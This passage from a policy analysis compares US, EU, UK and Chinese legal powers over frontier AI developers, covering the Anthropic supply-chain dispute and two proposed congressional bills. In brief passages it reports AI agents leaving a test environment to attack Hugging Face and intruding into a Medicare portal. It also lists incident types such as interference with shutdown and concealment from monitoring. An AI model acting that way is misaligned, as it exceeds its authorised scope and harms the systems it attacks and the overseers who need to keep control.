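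Anthropic objected to two uses, lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, so the dispute wasn't about hacking. But officials could use the same laws, or a few others written for sanctions, purchasing or product safety, to make demands of the developer of a model with advanced hacking ability.

### The Defense Production Act

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the act gives the president several powers that could reach an AI developer:

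- Priority orders: The government's order "shall take priority over performance under any other contract or order". Officials go to the front of the queue for a product the company already sells. Agencies do this regularly.
- Compelled contracts and allocation: The president can make a capable company accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he thinks necessary. Officials used this to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, but have otherwise rarely used it.
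- Information gathering: The president can demand reports and records. President Biden's short-lived reporting duty for developers rested on this power.

Wilfully disobeying can bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

The reporting duty Biden imposed is the only known use of the act on AI developers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed Hegseth's threat to go further as an undisputed fact in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By that Friday, however, the administration had apparently dropped the idea, according to Lawfare. In July, Axios reported that Trump had still not invoked the act.

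The main doubt about the law is whether it can make a company supply something it doesn't sell. By default, Commerce Department regulations let a company reject an order for a product it doesn't supply. The Pentagon could have argued that Claude without Anthropic's contractual restrictions was the same model on different terms, and Anthropic could have replied that it offered no such service to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government, but that an order to retrain Claude without its refusals would be harder to defend because a retrained model looks much more like a new product.

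Priority orders under the Defense Production Act would have suited the government's lack of access to Mythos better than Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic. In spring 2026, CISA and the Federal Reserve did not have the model, though Anthropic was already supplying it to Glasswing partners. An order giving the agencies priority would have required Anthropic to supply an existing product, and the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. Nobody has reported that officials considered such an order.

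The act is much less useful for stopping a release. In theory, the president could use the allocation power to decide who gets a model. But he can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. A model that can serve millions of people at once is hard to call scarce, although the chips it runs on may be scarce.

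The powers are also temporary. As of February, when Rozenshtein wrote, Congress had extended the act through September 2026. The power to gather information lasts two years longer than the rest of the act, so the government could still demand reports after losing the power to order products.

### Buying power and National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

A government can set conditions on what it buys without a special statute. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, and Rozenshtein notes that officials had 180 days to do it. A developer has to accept the clause to get a contract, but it is free to turn the contract down. Anthropic accepted most of what the Pentagon asked for but kept its two exceptions.

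The contract at stake was worth at most $200 million, so it gave the Pentagon limited influence over a company of Anthropic's size. That could explain why Hegseth also threatened Anthropic's business with other customers.

Anthropic's restrictions on military use were weaker than the dispute over them suggests. The military used separate Claude Gov models, and after delivering one, Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the usage policy was only a written promise. Refusals trained into a model, however, work without anyone at Anthropic monitoring its use. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic helped arrange suitable access.

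On 5 June, three days after the executive order on frontier models, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. Three provisions of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) affect access:

- Section 2(c): Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.
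- Section 3(b): Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. They can grant waivers of up to a year.
- Section 4(a): Within 120 days, or by 3 October, agencies had to revise their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers.

The memorandum binds agencies but gives them no power over a developer that doesn't want government contracts. Companies that do want them can expect the policies to appear in the terms, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Section 4(a) could shorten agencies' wait for a new model, but only if the developer agrees to sell it.

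Section 2(c) fits poorly with the way developers control hacking models. Anthropic can withdraw Mythos at any time, and the memorandum tells agencies to eliminate that kind of control over their vital systems. An agency that wanted to build such a system on Mythos could get a waiver or ask for a separate copy like Claude Gov, but Anthropic couldn't watch a separate copy for misuse. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, the Commerce Department relied on Anthropic's control when its export order led the company to switch off Mythos 5.

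### The supply-chain designation and two courts

Anthropic did not give way by the 27 February deadline. That afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Bessent said on 2 March that the Treasury was ending its use of Anthropic's products, and six weeks later the Treasury was asking for Mythos.

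The Pentagon then formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes with similar but not identical definitions of the term. Anthropic challenged the designation under each statute in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
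| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August, with a permanent injunction | Upheld on 25 September, two to one |

Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that Anthropic was not an adversary under section 3252. The section also covers only certain sensitive systems, so it couldn't support Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. Her evidence included an email from 4 March, the day after the designation, in which the official who had written the case against Anthropic told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon can still buy from other companies under her ruling.

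The D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend the other designation in April. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In its September decision, the majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without meaning any harm. It was enough that Anthropic had trained Claude with restrictions that stopped it from doing certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because contract talks failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements.

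Judge Karen Henderson dissented and would have read "manipulate" in light of the neighboring words "sabotage" and "maliciously". She wrote that a contractor would now have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Both courts could be right about their own statute, since "any person" is clearly broader than "an adversary", but they drew opposite conclusions from the same events about why the government acted. Lin has the better evidence on motive in the email and Hegseth's post, which accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". The majority can point out that the Pentagon kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy, until the talks failed.

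The majority's reading of "manipulate" matters most for hacking models. A developer that trains a model to refuse to write exploits restricts what the product will do, and under this reading that could make the developer a supply-chain risk if the Pentagon wants exploits. The Pentagon could in principle blacklist a company for the same strong safeguards that the White House asks developers to put in public models.

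Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that when a supplier of vital AI reserves control over lawful military uses, it creates uncertainty for commanders. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker one for a designation that also restricts what other companies may use. In Lin's case, Anthropic estimated that all the government's measures would likely reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", far more than the contract was worth.

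Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Such requests usually fail, but in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) thinks this one has a better chance because of the dissent and the conflicting ruling. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive.

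In the meantime, contractors must treat the designation as in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. It applies to work done for the government, but lawyers disagree about whether that includes, for example, using an accounting tool that runs on Claude. The designation doesn't stop Anthropic from releasing a model or require it to hand one over.

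### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

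The president could use the act to forbid an American developer from serving named foreign customers, or to stop Americans from doing business with a Chinese AI company. The 2026 measures against Anthropic and OpenAI were not based on it. The closest precedent is the June 2024 ban on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. The Commerce Department barred the company from selling or updating its products in the United States, under rules that draw on the act.

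The president could use the act against an American developer only if the danger came largely from abroad, which is easier to show for Chinese hackers than for a model built in San Francisco. The president also can't use the act to regulate trade in "information or informational materials", with limited exceptions. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A language model's answers are mostly text, so a developer could make a similar argument, but no court has ruled on it.

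Courts have also become less willing to find new powers in old emergency laws. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which rested on this act. He adds that the same scepticism could limit use of the Defense Production Act.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU wrote its powers specifically for AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to take four steps against the provider of a general-purpose model:

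1. It asks for documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act.
2. Under Article 92, it evaluates the model if the information is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the ordinary programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply with its duties or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also require the provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".
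4. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that breaks its duties, refuses access or ignores a required measure.

As far as is publicly known, the Commission has taken only the first step, in its letters of August 2026. No evaluation, restriction or fine has been reported.

Article 92 gives the Commission the right, which CAISI and AISI lack, to test a model even if its developer would rather not cooperate. A provider that grants access but gives no other help has probably complied, and the evaluators would then have to find the best tools and settings themselves.

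The procedure is also slow compared with the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June, which gave the company 90 minutes to comply. The Commission must consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model, and must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply before it imposes a fine. The provider can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. This gives a developer far more protection than Anthropic had, but the Commission would struggle to stop a dangerous release on the day it happens.

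The act works best on models that companies sell in the EU. A restriction under Article 93 would take a model off the European market but would not affect customers elsewhere. It would do little about a model that the developer has chosen not to sell, such as Mythos Preview.

### Britain and China

Britain has no law on frontier models. In July 2024, the new Labour government promised to seek "appropriate legislation" for the companies developing the most powerful models, but AISI still relies on agreements with developers. Ministers can block the takeover of an AI company on security grounds, but this power does not help them with an American company that is not being taken over.

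AISI got early access to Mythos Preview in April through the agreements, but the American order cut off its access to Anthropic's newest models in June, and no British law could restore it.

Compulsion might not have worked better. In early 2025, the British government reportedly ordered Apple, under a surveillance law, to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple instead withdrew the strongest encryption option from British customers. A foreign developer could similarly respond to a British testing law by keeping its best model out of the country.

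China has broader powers over companies that operate there. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a category that in practice includes most chatbots. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. Officials can inspect a service, require the company to explain its training data and algorithms, and order the company to suspend it. If a foreign service breaks the rules, they can have it blocked.

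China's registration system is the kind of licensing system that the White House denies having, but Chinese officials built it to control the content that models produce. The technical standard for the assessment calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, on subjects such as subversion and discrimination, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. A model could pass and still be very good at writing exploits. The measures also exempt research and internal use, so a Chinese company could develop a hacking model without registering it, as long as it didn't offer the model to the public.

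### The tools side by side

The table compares these powers with the tools that governments and developers have used since April. Penalties are maximums.

| Tool | Whom it binds | Speed | Penalty | Court review | Foreign or openly released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings and briefings | Nobody | Hours to days | None | None | Officials can warn about any model |
| Bank supervisors' guidance | Banks, in practice | Weeks | Findings, then a formal direction | Of a direction | Strengthens banks whichever model attackers use |
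| Voluntary testing, Gold Eagle, the September accord | Nobody | Up to 30 days for the June order's review | None | None | Testers need no consent for open models; the August framework reportedly excludes them |
| US state disclosure laws | Developers above 10^26 operations | 72 hours to 15 days for incidents | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | When the state sues | Cover open models; hard to enforce abroad |
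| EU AI Act | Providers of models on the EU market | Days for incident reports; probably months for a restriction | 3% of turnover or €15 million | EU Court of Justice | Covers foreign providers and open models with systemic risk |
| Duties to report software flaws | Makers of software and devices | 24 hours in the EU, two days in China | In the EU, €15 million or 2.5% of turnover from December 2027 | Ordinary courts | Apply whichever model found the flaw |
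| Developer's access terms | Its customers | Immediate | Loss of access | Mostly contract law | None over other companies' models |
| Export-control letter | The company that receives it | Same day | $1 million and 20 years in prison | Narrow | Weak over foreign models; doesn't apply to published software |
| Request to delay a release | Nobody | Days | None stated | Very difficult | Works on companies with something to lose in the US |
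| Defense Production Act | Companies within US jurisdiction | Days | $10,000 and a year in prison | Yes, including emergency motions | Little over foreign companies; no use for open models |
| Contract terms and NSPM-11 | Agencies, and suppliers that sign | Months | Loss of the contract | Contract claims | Agencies can refuse any model |
| Supply-chain designation | The Pentagon and its contractors | Days | Exclusion from government work | For section 4713, a petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days | Can keep a model out of government systems |
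| Emergency economic powers | Anyone under US jurisdiction | Days after a declaration | $1 million and 20 years in prison | Yes, usually deferential | Strong over foreign companies; exemption for information |
| Chinese registration | Public AI services in China | Often months before launch | Fines or suspension | Limited in practice | Officials can block foreign services |

The 60-day limit comes from Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

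### Why nobody can recall published weights

Each of these powers applies to a person or company that controls something. Anthropic could obey the Commerce Department within hours because every request to Fable 5 passed through its servers. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot control copies that others have downloaded. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

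A government can order a model's publisher and hosts such as Hugging Face to delete their pages for it. That makes the model harder to find, but anyone who already has the file can still share it. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone leaked them within about a week. Meta got copies taken down from some websites, but people kept sharing them. Similarly, the ban on Kaspersky stopped sales and updates but didn't remove the software from computers that already ran it.

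The Commission's power to "recall" a model has the same problem. A provider can ask its known business customers to stop using the weights, but it doesn't know who else has them. A ban on using them would mostly affect law-abiding companies, including those testing their own defences, while criminals kept their copies. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) argues more generally that action after a release may fail with open-source models.

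Officials would therefore have to act before publication. In the United States, an export-control letter is probably the most direct way, since the weights would still be unpublished technology. A developer that wanted to publish them could then argue, as Bernstein did about his encryption program, that the government was requiring it to get permission to speak.

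## What a law on disclosure and access would have to settle

In 2026, officials used export-control and procurement statutes against Anthropic that Congress had written before any company sold access to a large language model. On 23 July, two pairs of U.S. House members, each made up of a Republican and a Democrat, introduced bills that would create powers specifically for AI. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, combines disclosure duties, audits and emergency orders. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let officials order a shutdown.

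Neither bill is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Unless this Congress passes them before it ends on 3 January 2027, both bills will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. A veto is possible, since Trump has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). There are openings for bipartisan bills, but their scope and timing are uncertain,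 according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The Center for American Progress, a policy institute, wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Another institute, the Federation of American Scientists, proposes in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) to keep the voluntary June order but add independent assessors and published criteria for trusted partners.

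### What triggers the law

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as California's law does, so a developer can tell in advance whether its model will count. The Kill Switch Act instead covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. If a chip that does 10^15 operations a second rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours, or 1.8 × 10^26 operations. If the rent halves, the threshold doubles to 3.6 × 10^26 operations.

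A threshold in dollars exempts larger and larger models as computing gets cheaper. The bill partly corrects for this by requiring the Department of Homeland Security to update its definitions every year, taking cyber capabilities into account. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it. That looks like a mistake because developers keep learning to get more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a dangerous model may later need fewer than 10^26 operations.

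Measured capability is a better guide to danger than computing power, but rules based on it would apply too late to cover training, and someone has to set the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists objects that under the June order the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch an error. A sensible law could use computing power to decide who must test and report, and measured capability to decide what happens next.

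Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act depend on the Commerce secretary finding that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such a finding can cover dangers that no test anticipated, but it also gives officials the most discretion. The harm must be on the same scale as in California's law. Unlike California's definition, the bill's includes help with a "cyber weapon" if that help "is not publicly available", but the bill does not define "cyber weapon".

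That condition could decide a case like Fable 5. Anthropic argued in its defence in June that other models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Help that anyone can get from Kimi K2.7 is arguably publicly available. But another clause exempts public information only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model", which suggests that help from a rival's model doesn't count as public. A court would have to reconcile the two clauses.

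Under the Kill Switch Act, officials can act only after an incident has occurred. The main kinds of incident are interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitoring, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in economic damage. This protects developers from losing a product because of a prediction, but officials could not use the power to stop a release, however dangerous the model looked in testing.

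The bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". According to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), members of Congress used OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face to rally support for regulation. But the agents attacked during a test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. Homeland Security could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

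### Who tests

The FRONTIER Act would leave most testing to private firms. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw the report.

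Unlike an Illinois auditor, the verifier would also judge whether the developer's framework is good enough. Under the bill, that means the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This closes an important gap, but the judgement is very hard. The verifier might have to weigh faster repairs at thousands of hospitals against a small chance of a billion-dollar attack.

Private verifiers could hire more people, and pay them better, than CAISI can on its present budget. But developers choose and pay the verifiers, which creates a conflict of interest. The bill addresses this by having Commerce revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to be unsafe. However, the bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the licence is the main penalty a careless verifier faces. Without that protection, few firms might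 take the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them.

The Federation of American Scientists would instead use federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, and cleared federal agencies would make the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff. They work for government agencies under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. But the Pentagon, which has spent much of 2026 in court against Anthropic, would designate them, so their independence from the government is less convincing than their independence from industry.

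### Who decides, and for how long

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security before making a finding, but could overrule that official. The Kill Switch Act would give the decision to the secretary of homeland security, who would act through CISA's director and consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A cabinet member can act within hours, and Congress can call that person to explain. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing after a phone call had derailed the first signing of the June order, argued that stability would have to come from Congress. Either bill would provide stable procedures, but a phone call could still change the decision because the president can fire the secretary who makes it.

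The bills differ more over time limits. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act is first provisional and lasts up to 45 days. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it as often as necessary, but each renewal needs a new written finding based on current facts. The Kill Switch Act sets no limit. The Center for American Progress says "temporary" without specifying a length.

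If an order has an expiry date, officials must show that the danger still exists before extending it, which Lutnick never had to do while his June letter was in force. But a developer might wait for the order to lapse instead of fixing the problem. Allowing renewals based on new evidence addresses this reasonably well, though a secretary could keep renewing an order until the restriction was effectively permanent.

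### What officials and the public learn

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have learned more about two of this year's cases than it did under the laws in force. A developer that gives partners confidential access to a model for security reasons could delay its public report, but would have to send the report to the Commerce Department by the time the partners got access. If Project Glasswing's terms qualified as confidential access for security reasons, the department would have had a report on Mythos Preview weeks before the April announcement, because many partners were already using the model by then.

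The bill also counts "loss of control" as a reportable incident even if nobody gets hurt. So OpenAI would probably have had to report its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. But the report would have gone to Washington, and the bill doesn't require anyone to notify the victim.

Commerce would publish final orders with redactions and explain each kind of redaction. Provisional orders would go only to the developer and, within three days, to four congressional committees. The Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress but not publication. Some secrecy may be justified because an order has to describe the danger, and describing an unrepaired jailbreak could help people reproduce it. That is a reason to withhold the technical details, but not the existence of the order.

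Neither bill sets rules for choosing early users. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for early access based on what an organisation does. A water company could then check whether it qualifies, and reporters could check whether a company on the list does. A law could also settle whether developers may share a covered model with foreign governments. Conner lists this among the open questions about the unpublished August framework.

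### Who can appeal

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order. The secretary must show the developer the evidence, prove that it is adequate, and decide within 30 days. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set the order aside as arbitrary. This review is much broader than export law allows.

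But no court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on a claim that the act itself is unconstitutional. The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar provisional order could have ended before any judge examined the evidence. Supporters can argue that judges are badly placed to second-guess the government in the first days of a technical emergency. However, 45 days is a long time to go without review for a product whose lead over its rivals may last only a few months.

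The Kill Switch Act gives developers a quicker way to challenge an order. A developer can petition the secretary within 48 hours and go to the federal appeals court in Washington without waiting for the secretary's answer. The order stays in force in the meantime. Only the developer has these rights. A customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June shutdown, would have no right to a hearing under either bill.

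### A launch in three weeks

Suppose both bills are law and fully in effect. Three weeks before a general launch, a very large developer tells officials that its new model has crossed the cyber threshold in the developer's own framework. The developer's verifier finds that the filters are too weak. The table shows one possible course of events, with dates that fall within the bills' deadlines.

| Day | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
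|---|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier checks whether its last assessment still holds | The report has no legal effect |
| 5 | The verifier concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and has 72 hours to tell the Commerce secretary | Nothing |
| 14 | After giving the developer a chance to fix the filters, the secretary limits the model to vetted defenders | Nothing |
| 16 | The developer asks for a hearing | Nothing |
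| 21 | Only the defenders get the model | The developer launches the model for everyone |
| 30 | The restriction continues | An agent breaks into a hospital network on its own, and Homeland Security orders a shutdown |
| 32 | The restriction continues | Last day to petition the secretary; the developer can also go to court |
| 46 | The secretary rejects the appeal and issues a final order; the developer can now sue | The shutdown continues |
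| 136 | The final order expires unless the secretary renews it | The shutdown continues unless the secretary or a court ends it |

The FRONTIER Act could prevent the attack on the hospital, but the public might wait 115 days longer for the model. If the verifier was wrong about the filters, that delay would achieve nothing. Under the Kill Switch Act, the model would launch on time, but the hospital would suffer the harm from any mistake.

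The outcomes differ even more if a criminal directs the model to attack the hospital. This probably wouldn't count as loss of control, because the model would be pursuing its user's goal. Homeland Security might have to wait until the attack had killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage. The Kill Switch Act is much better suited to runaway agents than to the danger that made officials worry about Mythos.

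### State laws and the developers' positions

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, audits or incident reports. The word "enforce" suggests that California could no longer apply its law, though "new" leaves some room to argue that it could. The ban has no end date. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, criticising a three-year ban on state laws in the bill. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he says, but the three-year limit appears in an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes.

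On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would keep stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She has not released the full text. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, wants one national standard because conflicting state rules cost small companies the most. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue, but that figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI. Conflicting state laws are a real problem in areas such as age checks, but less so for frontier models, since New York and Illinois copied much of California's law.

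In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called an earlier proposal for a ten-year ban on state AI laws "too blunt". He urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods and publish their plans for reducing risk before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anthropic already publishes such documents, so the requirement would cost it little and would stop competitors from saving money by doing less.

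OpenAI would prefer mandatory CAISI tests, without officials picking its customers. That arrangement would suit OpenAI, which already works with CAISI and had to delay GPT-5.6 in June. Self-interest helps explain why both companies are more comfortable with disclosure and testing than with a power to stop a launch, though it doesn't make either position wrong.

### Delay, foreign rivals, large firms and political abuse

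The FRONTIER Act best addresses the concern about delaying defenders, because an order can apply to particular people or uses. The secretary could block general sale but let hospitals' security teams keep access. The Kill Switch Act would not delay a launch, but a complete shutdown would also cut off defenders. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that an extra assessor takes time but calls the delay manageable, since the centres it names already have staff and contracts. It may be right about the staff, but if a developer reports a model three weeks before launch and officials want the full 30 days that the June order allows, the launch is still delayed by nine days.

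No proposal fully answers the objection about foreign rivals. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer that does business in the United States, including Chinese ones, but an American order can't stop people elsewhere from downloading a Chinese model's weights. A supporter's statement on Rep. Lieu's website argues that developers able to shut down their agents will release them sooner and win customers in riskier markets. That may be true for hospitals and banks, which need to trust what they buy. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue more convincingly that without an orderly process, a serious attack would lead to hasty and indiscriminate rules. Those could set American developers back much further than a 45-day order.

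Both bills try to avoid entrenching large firms by giving them the heaviest duties. Scott Franklin, a Florida congressman quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, says the FRONTIER Act covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. Annual audits would apply only to companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so a typical start-up would be exempt. A well-funded challenger with modest sales might still need an audit, and would have far less revenue than OpenAI to pay for it. The published criteria for trusted partners would help security companies that compete with Glasswing's first members.

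Political abuse is the hardest objection to answer. The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. The clause might even cover informal requests like the one to OpenAI in June, because it applies to "any action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a model. But officials could avoid it by giving another reason. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and a future secretary could do the same.

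The delay before a court can act is also a weakness. If a secretary served a provisional order on 25 September of an election year, it could last until 9 November, after the vote, and no judge could examine the evidence before then unless a final order came first. Shortening the period to two weeks, or letting a judge review the order immediately while it stayed in force, would remove most of this risk.

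The Center for American Progress wants the safeguards it proposes to apply whichever law officials use, which would close the gap in the FRONTIER Act's clause. The congressional override it proposes is harder to arrange, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by a vote of its own members. Congress has to pass a law, which the president can veto, so overriding a restriction that the president supports would usually take two-thirds of both chambers. Congress could avoid this by writing the original law so that every restriction expires after, say, 60 days unless Congress passes another law to extend it.
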